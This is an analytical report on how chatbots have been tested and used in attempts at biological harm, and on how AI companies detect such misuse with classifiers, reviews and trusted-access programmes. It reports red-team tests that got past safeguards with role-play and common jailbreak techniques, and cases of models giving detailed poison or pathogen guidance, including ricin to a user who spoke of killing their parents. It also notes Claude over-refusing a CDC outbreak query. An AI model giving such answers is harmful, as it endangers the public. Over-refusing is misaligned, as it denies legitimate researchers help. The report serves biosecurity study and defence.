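# Observed real-world attempts to use chatbots for biological harm

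## What counts as an attempt, and where the evidence comes from

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini can explain a great deal of biology, and scientists, governments and the companies themselves worry that somebody will use one to make a biological weapon. Biological attacks have been rare. According to *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, a New York Times investigation from April 2026, there have been a few dozen fairly small ones worldwide since 1970, including the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Much of the public argument about chatbots and biological weapons draws on experiments in which researchers or officials put dangerous questions to a model and study the answers. Evidence about real users who intend harm is newer, and there is much less of it. It consists of a few company reports, some leaks, some arrests,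 and an older body of research on terrorist plots.

A biological agent is a living organism or virus that can cause disease, such as a bacterium or a poxvirus. A toxin is a poison that a living thing makes, such as ricin, which comes from castor beans. Some biological agents spread from person to person, but toxins do not, so a toxin harms only the people exposed to it.

Dual-use research produces results that can be used for medicine or defence and also for a weapon. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat-intelligence report (a company's published account of misuse that it investigated and stopped), gives the example of botulinum toxin. Several nations pursued the toxin as a weapon, and doctors now use tiny amounts of it, as Botox, to treat migraines and wrinkles. Somebody who asks a chatbot about it could have either use in mind, or neither.

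Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available sources, such as a search engine, a library or a knowledgeable friend. Anthropic uses the word a little differently, to mean how much more harm an actor caused with AI than they would have without it, and looks at the speed, scale and depth of what the actor did. That works for computer crime, where there are victims to count, but less well when police stop a would-be poisoner before anyone is harmed, because that person may still have learned a lot from a chatbot.

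### The ladder of seriousness

An attempt is a real user's effort to get a deployed model's help in causing harm with a biological agent or toxin. A deployed model is one that the public or paying customers can use. A user who asks for a poison to kill a relative has made an attempt even if the model refuses. The user must intend harm, though, and intent is usually the hardest part to establish.

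Attempts also differ enormously in how far they go. A ladder of six rungs keeps them apart.

| Rung | What the person has done | Evidence that can place a user there |
|---|---|---|
| Curious question | Asked how a pathogen or poison works, with no sign of a plan | The chat log |
| Question with stated harmful intent | Asked for help and said that the purpose is to hurt someone | The user's own words in the log |
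| Sustained or concealed work | Come back to the subject over days or weeks, or hidden who they are or what the work is for | Message counts, login and payment records, links between accounts |
| Acquiring materials | Bought, stolen or gathered an organism, the source of a toxin, or equipment | Purchase records, a search of a home or laboratory |
| Producing an agent | Made a pathogen or toxin, or started to | Laboratory analysis of what the police seized |
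| Attack | Used it on people, animals or crops, or tried to | Victims, samples, witnesses |

A curious question does not count as an attempt. It is on the ladder because nearly everyone who types "ricin" into a chatbot is just curious, and because a student, a novelist and a poisoner can all type the same sentence. A statement of harmful intent is the lowest rung that can count, but even then the log contains only the statement, and people joke, write fiction, and talk about doing things they would never do.

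Sustained or concealed work is the hardest rung to interpret, because people can have reasons for effort and secrecy other than intending harm. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on scientists who had used Claude and hidden their locations. Anthropic does not sell its service in their regions, which is enough to explain the hiding, and the company says it does not assert that they intended harm. So even when there is good evidence that a user belongs on this rung, there may be no good evidence that they made an attempt.

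Chat logs usually can't establish that someone acquired materials or went further. A user may tell a chatbot about a purchase, but confirming it requires evidence such as a receipt or a jar of the material, and it is usually police who find it.

The ladder ranks conduct by how far it has gone, not by how dangerous the person is. Anthropic argues that open malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated actor, since a capable one would know that AI companies look for it and would present the work as ordinary science. Some of the people doing the work may not know its purpose. Anthropic cites the precedent of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed that their work was basic or defensive. The argument seems right, but a lack of stated malice doesn't show that a user is a sophisticated attacker, because innocent researchers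 don't state any either. To tell the two apart, an investigator needs information from outside the conversation, such as who employs the user and who pays for the project.

Uplift, or how much the chatbot helped, is separate from how far a person got. In the ricin plot in India, police accused a doctor of trying to extract the toxin from castor beans, which would put him at the stage of producing an agent if the accusation holds. OpenAI's spokesperson told The New York Times that, based on public reports, he had sought information that was already accessible online. Both accounts can be true, because a person can reach a late stage with little help from the model. Someone else could get a detailed answer and do nothing with it.

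Terrorism researchers use a coarser scale. One in War on the Rocks, made for a dataset of plots involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, has three steps: plot or pursuit, possession, and use. "Plot or pursuit" covers everything from a group discussing the possibility to a failed effort to get an agent. That is sensible for cases known from trials and news reports, but it would put almost everything a chat log can contain into one category, so the ladder above has more rungs at the bottom.

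### Tests

Some of the most alarming published conversations about biological weapons do not count as attempts, because experts, reporters or officials were testing what the model would do.

The best-known transcripts appeared in The New York Times. AI companies hire a small group of specialists to vet their products for catastrophic risks, and some of them gave the newspaper more than a dozen chatbot conversations. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, had tested one company's model before its release. He said it explained how to make a notorious pathogen resist treatment and then planned the pathogen's release. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shared chats with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. He sometimes poses as a crime writer or an ethicist, and often as a version of himself. An anonymous third scientist asked a Google research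 tool for a protocol for a virus that had once caused a pandemic, and received an 8,000-word answer. He thought the answer was partly wrong but would still be of real help to someone with bad intentions.

The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied that the chats did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in Manhattan, doubted that a do-it-yourselfer could build a virus, though he did worry about experienced people using AI. The transcripts alone can't resolve this dispute about uplift, since nobody tested the answers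 in a laboratory.

The second example is an official test that did not concern biology. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for the US Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 without telling their developers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18, 2026, reports that two of the chatbots produced plans for bombings and two produced plans for attacks on the power grid, each in under 12 hours. Every chatbot refused, removed information or suspended the account at some point, but GAO got past these obstacles each time with common techniques.

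According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), investigators randomly assigned the chatbots to the two scenarios and tested each chatbot once. They checked the bomb plans with the commander of a fire department's bomb squad, among others. One run per chatbot is enough to prove that a chatbot can produce an attack plan, but it is very little evidence of how often that would happen or which product is safest. GAO did not disclose which chatbot had produced which plan.

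The effort behind a run also matters. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that GAO discussed more than 300 of its prompts with one of the companies, whose representatives said that about a third had led to benign answers, a third to refusals and a third to redirections towards something less harmful. These rough proportions leave little room for answers that the company itself counted as harmful, yet GAO got what it wanted. The harm may have come from combining replies that didn't look bad individually.

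According to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), the companies objected that there was no control group, so nobody can tell whether the investigators could have found the same material with a search engine. GAO concedes that the information was not new but says the chatbots saved time, taking hours instead of weeks or months. Without a control group, that comparison is a judgment, though a reasonable one. SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, also pointed out that GAO had used a paid American account, which the company treats as lower-risk and moderates under different rules.

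Both exercises give a fair idea of what a determined person could have got out of these products at the time, though all four companies told GAO that they had since improved their safeguards. Neither exercise involved a malicious user, so they don't show how many such people there are, what they ask for, whether they give up after a refusal, or what they do afterwards. Anthropic acknowledges the same limit in its own laboratory evaluations, which can measure a capability but can't show that anyone would use it to develop a weapon.

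A tester is also a poor stand-in for a plotter. Unlike many would-be attackers, Relman and Esvelt know what to ask and can recognise a good answer. But Relman said the model answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask", so the gap in expertise may matter less than it seems. A real plotter may also have months to spend, whereas GAO spent hours.

Tests can also be miscounted as attempts. One of the chatbots' operators locked GAO's account after GAO already had the plan. Anyone at that company who read only the conversation would have seen a user planning an attack. Esvelt, posing as a crime writer, must look odd too. Unless a company finds out who is behind an account, it can record a covert test as a real attempt, and any tally of suspicious users probably includes some testers.

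### Four sources of evidence

Evidence about real users comes from company monitoring, leaks to the press, criminal cases, and research based on interviews and plot databases.

In company monitoring, staff at AI developers investigate suspicious accounts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page on how the company's investigators work, lists four things that can draw attention to an account: a detection tool, an enforcement employee, an outside intelligence partner or information that is already public. The public sees what the company chooses to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report are the most notable and novel it had found, not typical misuse. It also says that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons.

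Cases leak when someone inside a company thinks outsiders should know about them and talks to journalists. The main example is the ChatGPT queries that the Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026. According to The Decoder's summary, *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, hundreds of users had asked about biological weapons and poisons.

The criminal cases come from police, prosecutors and courts. Investigators learn about the chatbot use after they already have a suspect, when they find the conversations or hear about them. In the Indian case, a lead investigator told The New York Times that the doctor had consulted ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches.

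Academic researchers produce the interviews and the plot databases. They can interview only former militants who are willing to talk, and can record only plots that have been made public. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes one such database, at the University of Maryland, with 593 events from 1990 to 2024. Its compilers used only open sources and interviewed none of the investigators, so it omits plots that security services stopped without publicity. Because most of the events predate ChatGPT, the database is a good record of what plotters did without chatbots but a poor source of evidence on chatbot use.

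Companies count accounts, courts count defendants, and databases count events, which may involve one person or a large organisation. An account can also cover many people. One that Anthropic investigated in 2026 belonged to a reseller (an intermediary that sells access to a model) with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Adding up hundreds of ChatGPT users, five Claude cases and one Indian doctor would therefore give a meaningless total, and these cases also stand on different rungs.

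## How a company detects biological misuse

Suppose a user with a year or two of college biology asks a chatbot for help growing a bacterium that armies once made into a weapon. Roughly six steps can follow before the case appears in a threat-intelligence report. The model may refuse, a safety classifier may block the exchange, and software or staff may review the rest of the account. A person may then read the conversation, investigators may search for linked accounts, and the company may ban the user. Anthropic and OpenAI publicly describe most of these steps, though a real case can skip some or start in the middle with an outside tip.

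Nearly every conversation drops out of the company's screening early. Some users are harmless, while others have given up, gone elsewhere or deceived someone. The reason matters for counting attempts, but the company may not be able to tell these cases apart.

### From the first answer to the ban

Developers train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. When it refuses the student's request, the refusal is only text, so a company that looked solely at alerts from its classifiers might never learn of it. If the student then stops writing, the company can't tell from the log whether they lost interest, were only curious, or went to a search engine.

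The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to refuse more readily, and on a wider range of dual-use topics, when the user has already been flagged as potentially high-risk. Harmful answers may therefore stop appearing in such a user's log because the model has become stricter, even though the user is still asking for them.

A safety classifier is a separate model that monitors exchanges with the chatbot. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report describes classifiers that check both the user's input and the model's output in real time, so they can stop an answer that the model would otherwise give. According to the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, the company's most capable general-access model at the time, Anthropic's own apps automatically pass a blocked request to a less capable model, Claude Opus, and tell the user so. Developers who connect their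 own software to Fable get a block by default, with a category of reason. A recorded block in the apps therefore doesn't always mean that the user got no answer, since Opus can still respond unless it refuses or its own classifier intervenes.

A conversation that no classifier flags may well never be reviewed. In 2025 Anthropic described a slower check on past conversations, which could be more accurate because nobody was waiting for a reply. By February 2026 it had "de-emphasized" this check after finding that it didn't produce enough to act on. That may be a sensible use of staff time, but it leaves fewer chances to find what the fast classifier missed. Anthropic also gives its weaker models fewer protections because it judges that they can't help much with a weapon, so an account may have no flags simply because its user is on a weaker model.

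A single question rarely shows what a user intends, so the company reviews a flagged exchange alongside the user's other conversations. These may give it a reason to investigate further or an innocent explanation, such as a semester of microbiology homework. OpenAI has an automated tool, called safety context, that connects warning signs from separate conversations. The Astra card reports tests of the tool on self-harm and violence, where often no single message makes the user's intent clear. Biology has the same difficulty, though success with self-harm doesn't guarantee success with virology. Anthropic also acts on patterns of behaviour. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported in 2025 that the company removes users who persistently attempt jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get round a model's safety training. Users dropped from review at this stage either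 looked harmless in context or had left too little context to judge.

A human reviewer then reads a short queue of conversations and decides whether each one is fiction, study, testing, research or something worse. Reviewers can weigh facts that the classifier isn't designed to consider. In one 2026 case, the classifier had already blocked every exchange about a grant application, but Anthropic still investigated, partly because the work was planned for a military institute. Reviewers also make mistakes, and wrongly closed cases look the same in the statistics as rightly closed ones.

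For the remaining cases, investigators try to establish what the user was doing and, as Anthropic puts it, "where the evidence allows", who is behind the account. They also look for other accounts run by the same operator. This can lower or raise the count of users even without new requests, since five accounts may belong to one person and a reseller's account may serve many.

Investigators can also start with institutions and then look at the conversations linked to them. Anthropic swept 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A sweep like this can find work that no classifier flagged, but somebody has to choose the institutions beforehand, and it would miss a poisoner acting alone.

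In the last step, the company bans the user it has found breaking its rules. It sometimes also improves its classifiers and warns governments or other companies. The broken rule may not concern biology. Anthropic banned some of the accounts in its 2026 biology cases for breaking its rules on location. Banned users can also regain access, as one operator did within days of Anthropic's ban in May 2026.

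### What the classifiers are for

Anthropic says it built its biological classifier to keep novices from getting information that would help them develop known biological weapons with potentially catastrophic impact. The company's system cards describe a novice as somebody with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The case of the student with the bacterium closely fits what the classifier was built to prevent.

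Someone who wants to poison a relative is much further from Anthropic's main concern. The February Risk Report puts biological threats with pandemic potential first, and a toxin can't cause a pandemic. In 2025 Anthropic told TIME that it was targeting only "the most pernicious" misuses, not trying to block them all. The model's own refusal may do more to stop a would-be poisoner than a classifier designed to prevent mass casualties.

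Anthropic also chose not to aim its classifier at experts doing new research. Two of the scientists in its September 2026 report worked on venoms and toxins largely unimpeded by the classifier. The company's reason is that new compounds of this kind may become medicines or poisons, and nobody can reliably infer a user's intent from highly technical text. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the components of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter that blocked research on how venom harms the body would have blocked that work too.

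Anthropic changed what it blocked for Fable 5, a model that can outperform experts on some complex biological tasks. The company launched it in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. Researchers then spent several weeks making the classifier more discriminating. After consulting experts inside and outside the company, they rewrote its "constitution", the rules that sort content into safeguarded and allowed. They used the new rules to produce training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally flagged harmful requests and dual-use research.

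As a safety margin, the classifier deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely harmless. The August update narrowed this margin, so questions about lab results, symptoms and coursework now mostly get through, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Claude Opus 5.

A flag on Fable may therefore mean only that a virologist asked about virology, whereas a flag on Opus suggests that the conversation came close to a known weapon.

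### Trusted access for biologists

That virologist has a legitimate complaint, and companies have responded with trusted-access programmes, in which they check who a user is and then loosen the safeguards for that user. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life-science professionals access to Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, explains that the two are one model with identical weights. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

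The argument for trusted-user programmes is that a user's employer, funder and laboratory may reveal what the text of a request can't. Anthropic calls these programmes the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities, and says other developers have taken similar steps.

Vetting has weaknesses too. The unwitting scientists of Biopreparat could have honestly passed a check of their credentials. The quality of a check also depends on who does it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an article on Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, describes about 50,000 contractors who had access to Claude without the blocking classifiers. Outside vendors had vetted them, and many of those vendors had no screening that could stop even a low-skilled threat actor. The contractors were testing and rating models and were not part of the verification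 programme, but a programme for biologists could fail in the same way.

Trusted access can also make misuse harder to detect. Once a company has loosened its classifiers for a verified biologist, an alarming request from that person may no longer trigger an alert. Anthropic addresses this by combining classifiers with checks on accounts and institutions, and by keeping enough data to notice misuse later. That approach seems right, and it means that verified users still need attention after they pass the check.

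### Published error rates

Recall is the share of real attempts that a detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. Anyone trying to estimate the number of attempts from the number of flags would want both rates for biology, measured on real traffic, but the 2026 figures mostly measure other things.

Anthropic's most prominent figure is the 85% by which the August update reduced biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model in its tests. This is a relative change. If there had been 1,000 fallbacks before, there would be 150 afterwards, but we can't tell from this how many harmless questions users asked in total, or how many of the remaining 150 fallbacks were mistakes. Recall (the share of harmful requests that are flagged) is also unknown, because Anthropic says only that harmful requests are "generally" flagged and doesn't give a rate. According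 to the June system card, Anthropic put robustness and coverage first at launch so that it could release Fable sooner, and left precision (the share of flags that are correct) for later.

The September card summarises tests of the model's own refusals across many kinds of harm. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. These tests cover only one layer of the system, and a biological classifier might well catch some of those responses.

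OpenAI tested Astra's refusals with its production safeguards, including classifiers, switched off. Attacker models wrote jailbreak prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, and half the prompts in each test came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. OpenAI reports high refusal rates for Astra. Earlier models did worse, as OpenAI expected, because the attackers had written the prompts to defeat those models. OpenAI warns that the earlier models' results don't represent their performance on real traffic.

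A single refusal rate can also make a model look safer than it is. If a hypothetical model refuses harmful requests 99% of the time and each try is independent, a user who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. OpenAI tests for this problem with an attacker who adapts over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attacks. This test is more relevant to a persistent plotter than a single refusal rate, and Astra did better on it than its predecessors.

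The older figures need even more care. In 2025 OpenAI treated its GPT-5 thinking model as having High capability in biology and chemistry under its own risk framework. AI CERTs, a certification vendor, gives a second-hand figure of 98.7% for the block rate of an OpenAI monitor that looks for biological and chemical risks. That figure comes from a simulation and covers only prompts already identified as risky, so it leaves out the attempts that nobody identifies, which matter most for recall.

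A small test can establish little about a classifier's false-positive rate. For example, Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration tested a classifier for nuclear weapons questions on a few hundred synthetic prompts. It caught 94.8% of the dangerous ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. If 300 of the prompts were harmless, that result would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true false-positive rate of up to about 1%. At a rate of 1%, 10 million harmless conversations would produce 100,000 false alarms.

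Companies have a decent reason to withhold some results. Anthropic published its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) in redacted form, partly to leave out information that could help threat actors, and a detailed account of what a classifier misses would help them. But even full disclosure wouldn't show what share of real attempts a company detects, because to calculate that, the company would have to know about the attempts it missed.

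### Why flags outnumber attempts

In a hypothetical example, a company uses a good two-stage detector to screen 10 million biology conversations, 10 of which are malicious. The first stage has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The second stage checks only the conversations flagged by the first, with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Conversations remaining | Malicious | Harmless |
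|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 9,999,990 |
| After the first stage | 9 | about 10,000 |
| After the second stage | about 8 | about 100 |

After the first stage, only about one in 1,100 flagged conversations is a real attempt. The detector wrongly flags just one harmless conversation in a thousand, but there are a million harmless conversations for every malicious one. The second stage raises the share of real attempts to about one in 13, but it misses another real attempt, bringing the total missed to two of the ten.

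The second stage is needed because people can review only a limited number of flags. In a separate system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents, staff read about 50 flagged cases a week by hand, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) by the blogger thezvi. At that rate, the 10,000 flags from the first stage would take almost four years to review, while the hundred or so that remain after the second would take about two weeks.

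The second stage of that agent monitor cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true ones. The assumption that the hypothetical second stage keeps 90% of real attempts may therefore be too optimistic. The example also assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes, but a plotter whose questions pass for ordinary research could easily fool both.

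The number of flagged conversations depends mostly on the classifier's settings and how many people talk about biology. If attempts rose tenfold, from 10 to 100, and nothing else changed, the first stage would flag about 10,090 conversations instead of 10,009. An analyst watching that total would probably dismiss the increase of less than 1% as noise. If attempts stayed at 10 but engineers cut the false positives by 85%, the total would fall to about 1,500, and a newspaper could wrongly report that biological misuse had collapsed.

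Bans come after more scrutiny, so fewer of them are obvious mistakes, but the number of bans doesn't measure the number of attempts either. The total can include one person banned five times, or someone banned for a jailbreak or a false location, and it leaves out the two plotters whom the detector missed.

The contractor episode shows the same filtering in practice. Between May 2025 and April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off both the blocking classifiers and the logging of flags on the platforms where contractors worked. The contractors generated about 133 million exchanges in that time. Anthropic later had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything the contractors had typed for harmful biological content. The Next Web reports that the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people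 deliberately tried to draw out harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations with possible dual use.

About 95% of the high-risk flags came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate testing. The result is fairly reassuring about these contractors, most of whose conversations were short, but paid contractors don't represent the public well. The review could also have missed a malicious contractor. Anthropic acknowledges that a threat actor could probably have got a job with one of its vendors before April 2026, and that a job testing the safeguards would have been enough. Such a person's transcripts would have been among the 378 from the testing exercises, and staff read only 30 of those, chosen at random. If exactly one of the 378 had been malicious, staff would have had about an 8% chance of reading it.

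## The ChatGPT queries reported in July 2026

On July 25, 2026, the Wall Street Journal published an investigation titled *AI Chatbots Know How to Make Deadly Biological Weapons. Some Will Teach You.* It reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make or use biological weapons and poisons since OpenAI upgraded the chatbot in summer 2025, and that some had received detailed instructions. OpenAI suspended their accounts without telling the authorities.

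Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, lists the Journal's sources for the story as current and former employees of the major AI labs, including OpenAI, and policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons. Pearl adds that the Journal doesn't fully explain how the queries were detected, but strongly implies that they came from ordinary use of ChatGPT rather than safety exercises.

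### The requests

Accounts of the investigation disagree about when the queries were made. Pearl places them in summer 2025 only, while The Decoder reports them from that summer onwards. The longer period is almost certainly right, because an article in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, *“부모 살해할 거야” 독극물 제조법 묻자 술술… AI의 섬뜩한 친절* (김, 2026), dates one request for ricin to early 2026. If the count runs from the release of GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, to the Journal's publication, it covers about 50 weeks, and "hundreds" could mean anything from 4 to 20 users a week.

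It is also slightly uncertain whether the figure counts users or inquiries. Pearl and The Decoder report hundreds of users, but another South Korean paper, the Electronic Times, reports hundreds of inquiries in *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술…“고교 지식만 있어도 따라 한다”* (이, 2026). The difference matters because one person can send a hundred inquiries. The Journal probably counted users, since most of the accounts say so.

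People asked how to make toxins, how to get pathogens to spread through the air, and how to weaken a vaccine's protection against a virus. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the queries concerned poisons. Neither Pearl nor 이 gives a numerical split, so the share about pathogens could be nearly half or close to nothing. The difference matters because only a pathogen could start an epidemic. The description also comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in the less catastrophic reading. Many poisons are synthetic, so some of these users may not have been asking about biology.

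CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) says that the upgrade prompted a surge in dangerous questions, and that insiders at the major labs also see a broader rise in queries about mass violence. The published accounts give no figure for the months before the upgrade, so they don't establish an increase. Closer monitoring alone could have produced the surge, since OpenAI was also tightening its biological safeguards that summer. eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons* lists automated systems and human reviewers who enforce the company's usage policies among the measures OpenAI described in 2025.

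### The answers

OpenAI employees said that some of the step-by-step guides ChatGPT gave these users were simple enough for a high-school biology student to follow. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges. They judged some "deadly accurate", according to people familiar with the matter whom the Journal quoted.

To be useful to a novice such as a teenager, an answer must be free of serious mistakes and simple enough to follow without a virologist's training. The accounts of the investigation don't establish how many of ChatGPT's answers were both accurate and simple.

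They also don't establish how many users got such an answer. Reportedly, not everyone who asked a dangerous question received the same level of detail, and the number who did is undisclosed. "Hundreds" refers to the people who asked. The number who received something usable could be a handful or a majority, and someone who reads only the headlines could easily confuse the two numbers.

The accounts also differ on how dangerous the experts judged the answers to be. 이 reports that some were precise enough to help cause real deaths, while CybersecAsia reports that they were potentially usable for mass-casualty attacks. Correct instructions for a toxin could fit the first description but fall far short of the second.

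Some of the replies may have been what OpenAI intended. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the model, describes a new training method called safe-completions. OpenAI had trained earlier models either to help fully or to refuse, depending on whether policy allowed the request. The new method focused instead on the safety of the model's output, so GPT-5 can answer a dual-use question in general terms and leave out the detail that would make the answer dangerous.

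A step-by-step guide from ChatGPT shows that something went wrong, because the method is meant to withhold that kind of detail. An answer to a question about a pathogen doesn't by itself show this. OpenAI's internal testing had reportedly shown that users could get past the safety filters, and some users reportedly did.

The ricin request from early 2026 is the clearest case of stated harmful intent. The user asked ChatGPT how to make the toxin, received a detailed explanation, and spoke of killing their parents, but accounts conflict on the order of events. 김 puts the threat first, as the purpose of the request. According to Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026), a Norwegian account, the user expressed the wish to kill only after receiving the guide. Giving detailed instructions for making a notorious poison is a failure in either case, but it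 is much worse if the user had already made the threat, since even a crude filter should catch a request that comes with one.

### The rating of GPT-5

According to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), OpenAI executives said in June 2025 that they expected forthcoming models to reach a high level of biological risk under the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for assessing catastrophic dangers. ChatGPT Agent, a version that can carry out tasks such as online shopping, reached that level in July 2025. Boaz Barak of OpenAI explained to Fortune (2025) that materials are less of an obstacle to making a biological weapon than a nuclear one, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill. He said that without safeguards, the agent could narrow the gap in knowledge.

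GPT-5 followed in August. OpenAI's threshold for a High rating is that a model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. According to the system card, OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met this threshold but applied the rating as a precaution, which activated the associated safeguards.

The High rating covered only part of GPT-5, a system in which a fast model answers most questions, a slower reasoning model takes the harder ones, and a router chooses between them. Smaller versions of the models take over once users reach their limit. In the card, OpenAI gives the High rating to the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. When OpenAI added known jailbreaks to prompts about non-violent crime, the reasoning model gave an unsafe answer 0.5% of the time and the fast model 6.6%. That test wasn't specific to biology. The accounts of the Journal's story don't identify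 which model wrote the guides, so some of the answers may have come from a model other than gpt-5-thinking.

What happened next is unclear and possibly disputed. The Decoder, citing the Journal, reports that employees kept finding problematic responses after the release, and that OpenAI nonetheless lowered GPT-5's risk rating that autumn. It gives no explanation from OpenAI for the change.

OpenAI's public documents show no obvious sign of the rating change the Journal reported. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 12, 2025) described the safety measures for GPT-5's successors as largely the same as those for GPT-5. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' web pages, recorded a September 2026 edit to OpenAI's page for the GPT-5 system card that left the precautionary wording about biology unchanged. Neither document disproves the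 Journal's report, because a company can lower an internal rating and keep the safeguards, and it has little reason to rewrite a safety document a year after publishing it. The addendum does, however, make it less likely that OpenAI removed its protections wholesale when it changed the rating.

OpenAI might have had a defensible reason to lower the rating. A precautionary rating is provisional, and if further tests had shown that novices got little real help, the company's own definition would have called for a lower one. The bad answers that employees kept finding don't settle whether the change was right, because they show that a safeguard failed, while the rating concerns how much the model could help a novice. But if employees were right that a high-school student could follow some of the guides, those answers were also evidence for keeping the rating. Without OpenAI's reasons or the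 test results, an outsider can't tell whether the company was right to lower it.

Commercial pressure is the less charitable explanation. According to The Decoder, executives told staff that the models shouldn't say "no" too often, because refusals would get in the way of health researchers. Digi.no describes a case of this from 2026, when Claude refused questions containing the word "pathogen" while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using it to trace a virus outbreak on a cruise ship. A company can sincerely worry about this and also profit from fewer refusals, so the executives' remark is weak evidence about why the rating changed.

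Soon after the dispute over the rating began, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which does such assessments, in July 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI denies this and says the team remains. Either way, the rating dates from 2025, so a reorganisation in 2026 can't explain it.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI told the Journal that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests and tests their safety before release. It said it can identify and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information, and that it passes queries to law enforcement when it judges them credible, real-world dangers. It has also reportedly strengthened its safeguards against the kind of requests that got through.

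The claim about evaluation has independent support. OpenAI says the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, began trying to break the company's biological safeguards in May 2025, including those for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The institute's testers had access to prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the internal reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. This access was unusually deep, which makes it hard to argue that OpenAI released GPT-5 without a serious check. The testing doesn't show how the safeguards performed afterwards with real users.

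The claim about disruption is harder to assess because the reports don't say when OpenAI suspended each account. The suspensions show that OpenAI did eventually find these accounts. Suspending an account stops the user from asking follow-up questions there, but the user can still follow any instructions they have already read. The amount of disruption therefore depends on how soon each suspension came.

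OpenAI had a reason to tolerate some delay. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, explains that the company worked with specialists to map how somebody might misuse AI for biology, and they concluded that making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of sustained work with the model. OpenAI therefore concentrated on detecting prolonged malicious use and on the steps where help would be most dangerous, instead of trying to block every worrying question. This plan makes sense for an epidemic pathogen, because the company gets many chances to notice the misuse, but it suits poisons less well. Somebody who wants to kill a parent may need only one good answer, and OpenAI says most of the queries were about poisons.

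### How much weight the story can bear

The sourcing is the most obvious weakness. The insiders are unnamed, and the Journal heard the verdict of "deadly accurate" from people familiar with the review. There is no public dataset of the conversations, so other experts can't check that verdict. They might well disagree with it, just as the specialists who read The New York Times's transcripts disagreed among themselves. Employees who talk to a newspaper about their company's failures are also likely to share the worst examples.

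OpenAI's reply, however, supports the core of the story. The company said that most of the queries were about poisons, which implies that the queries exist and that someone has sorted them. In the accounts of its response, OpenAI doesn't deny the reported number or the claim that some users got detailed answers, although it had a strong incentive to deny them if they were false.

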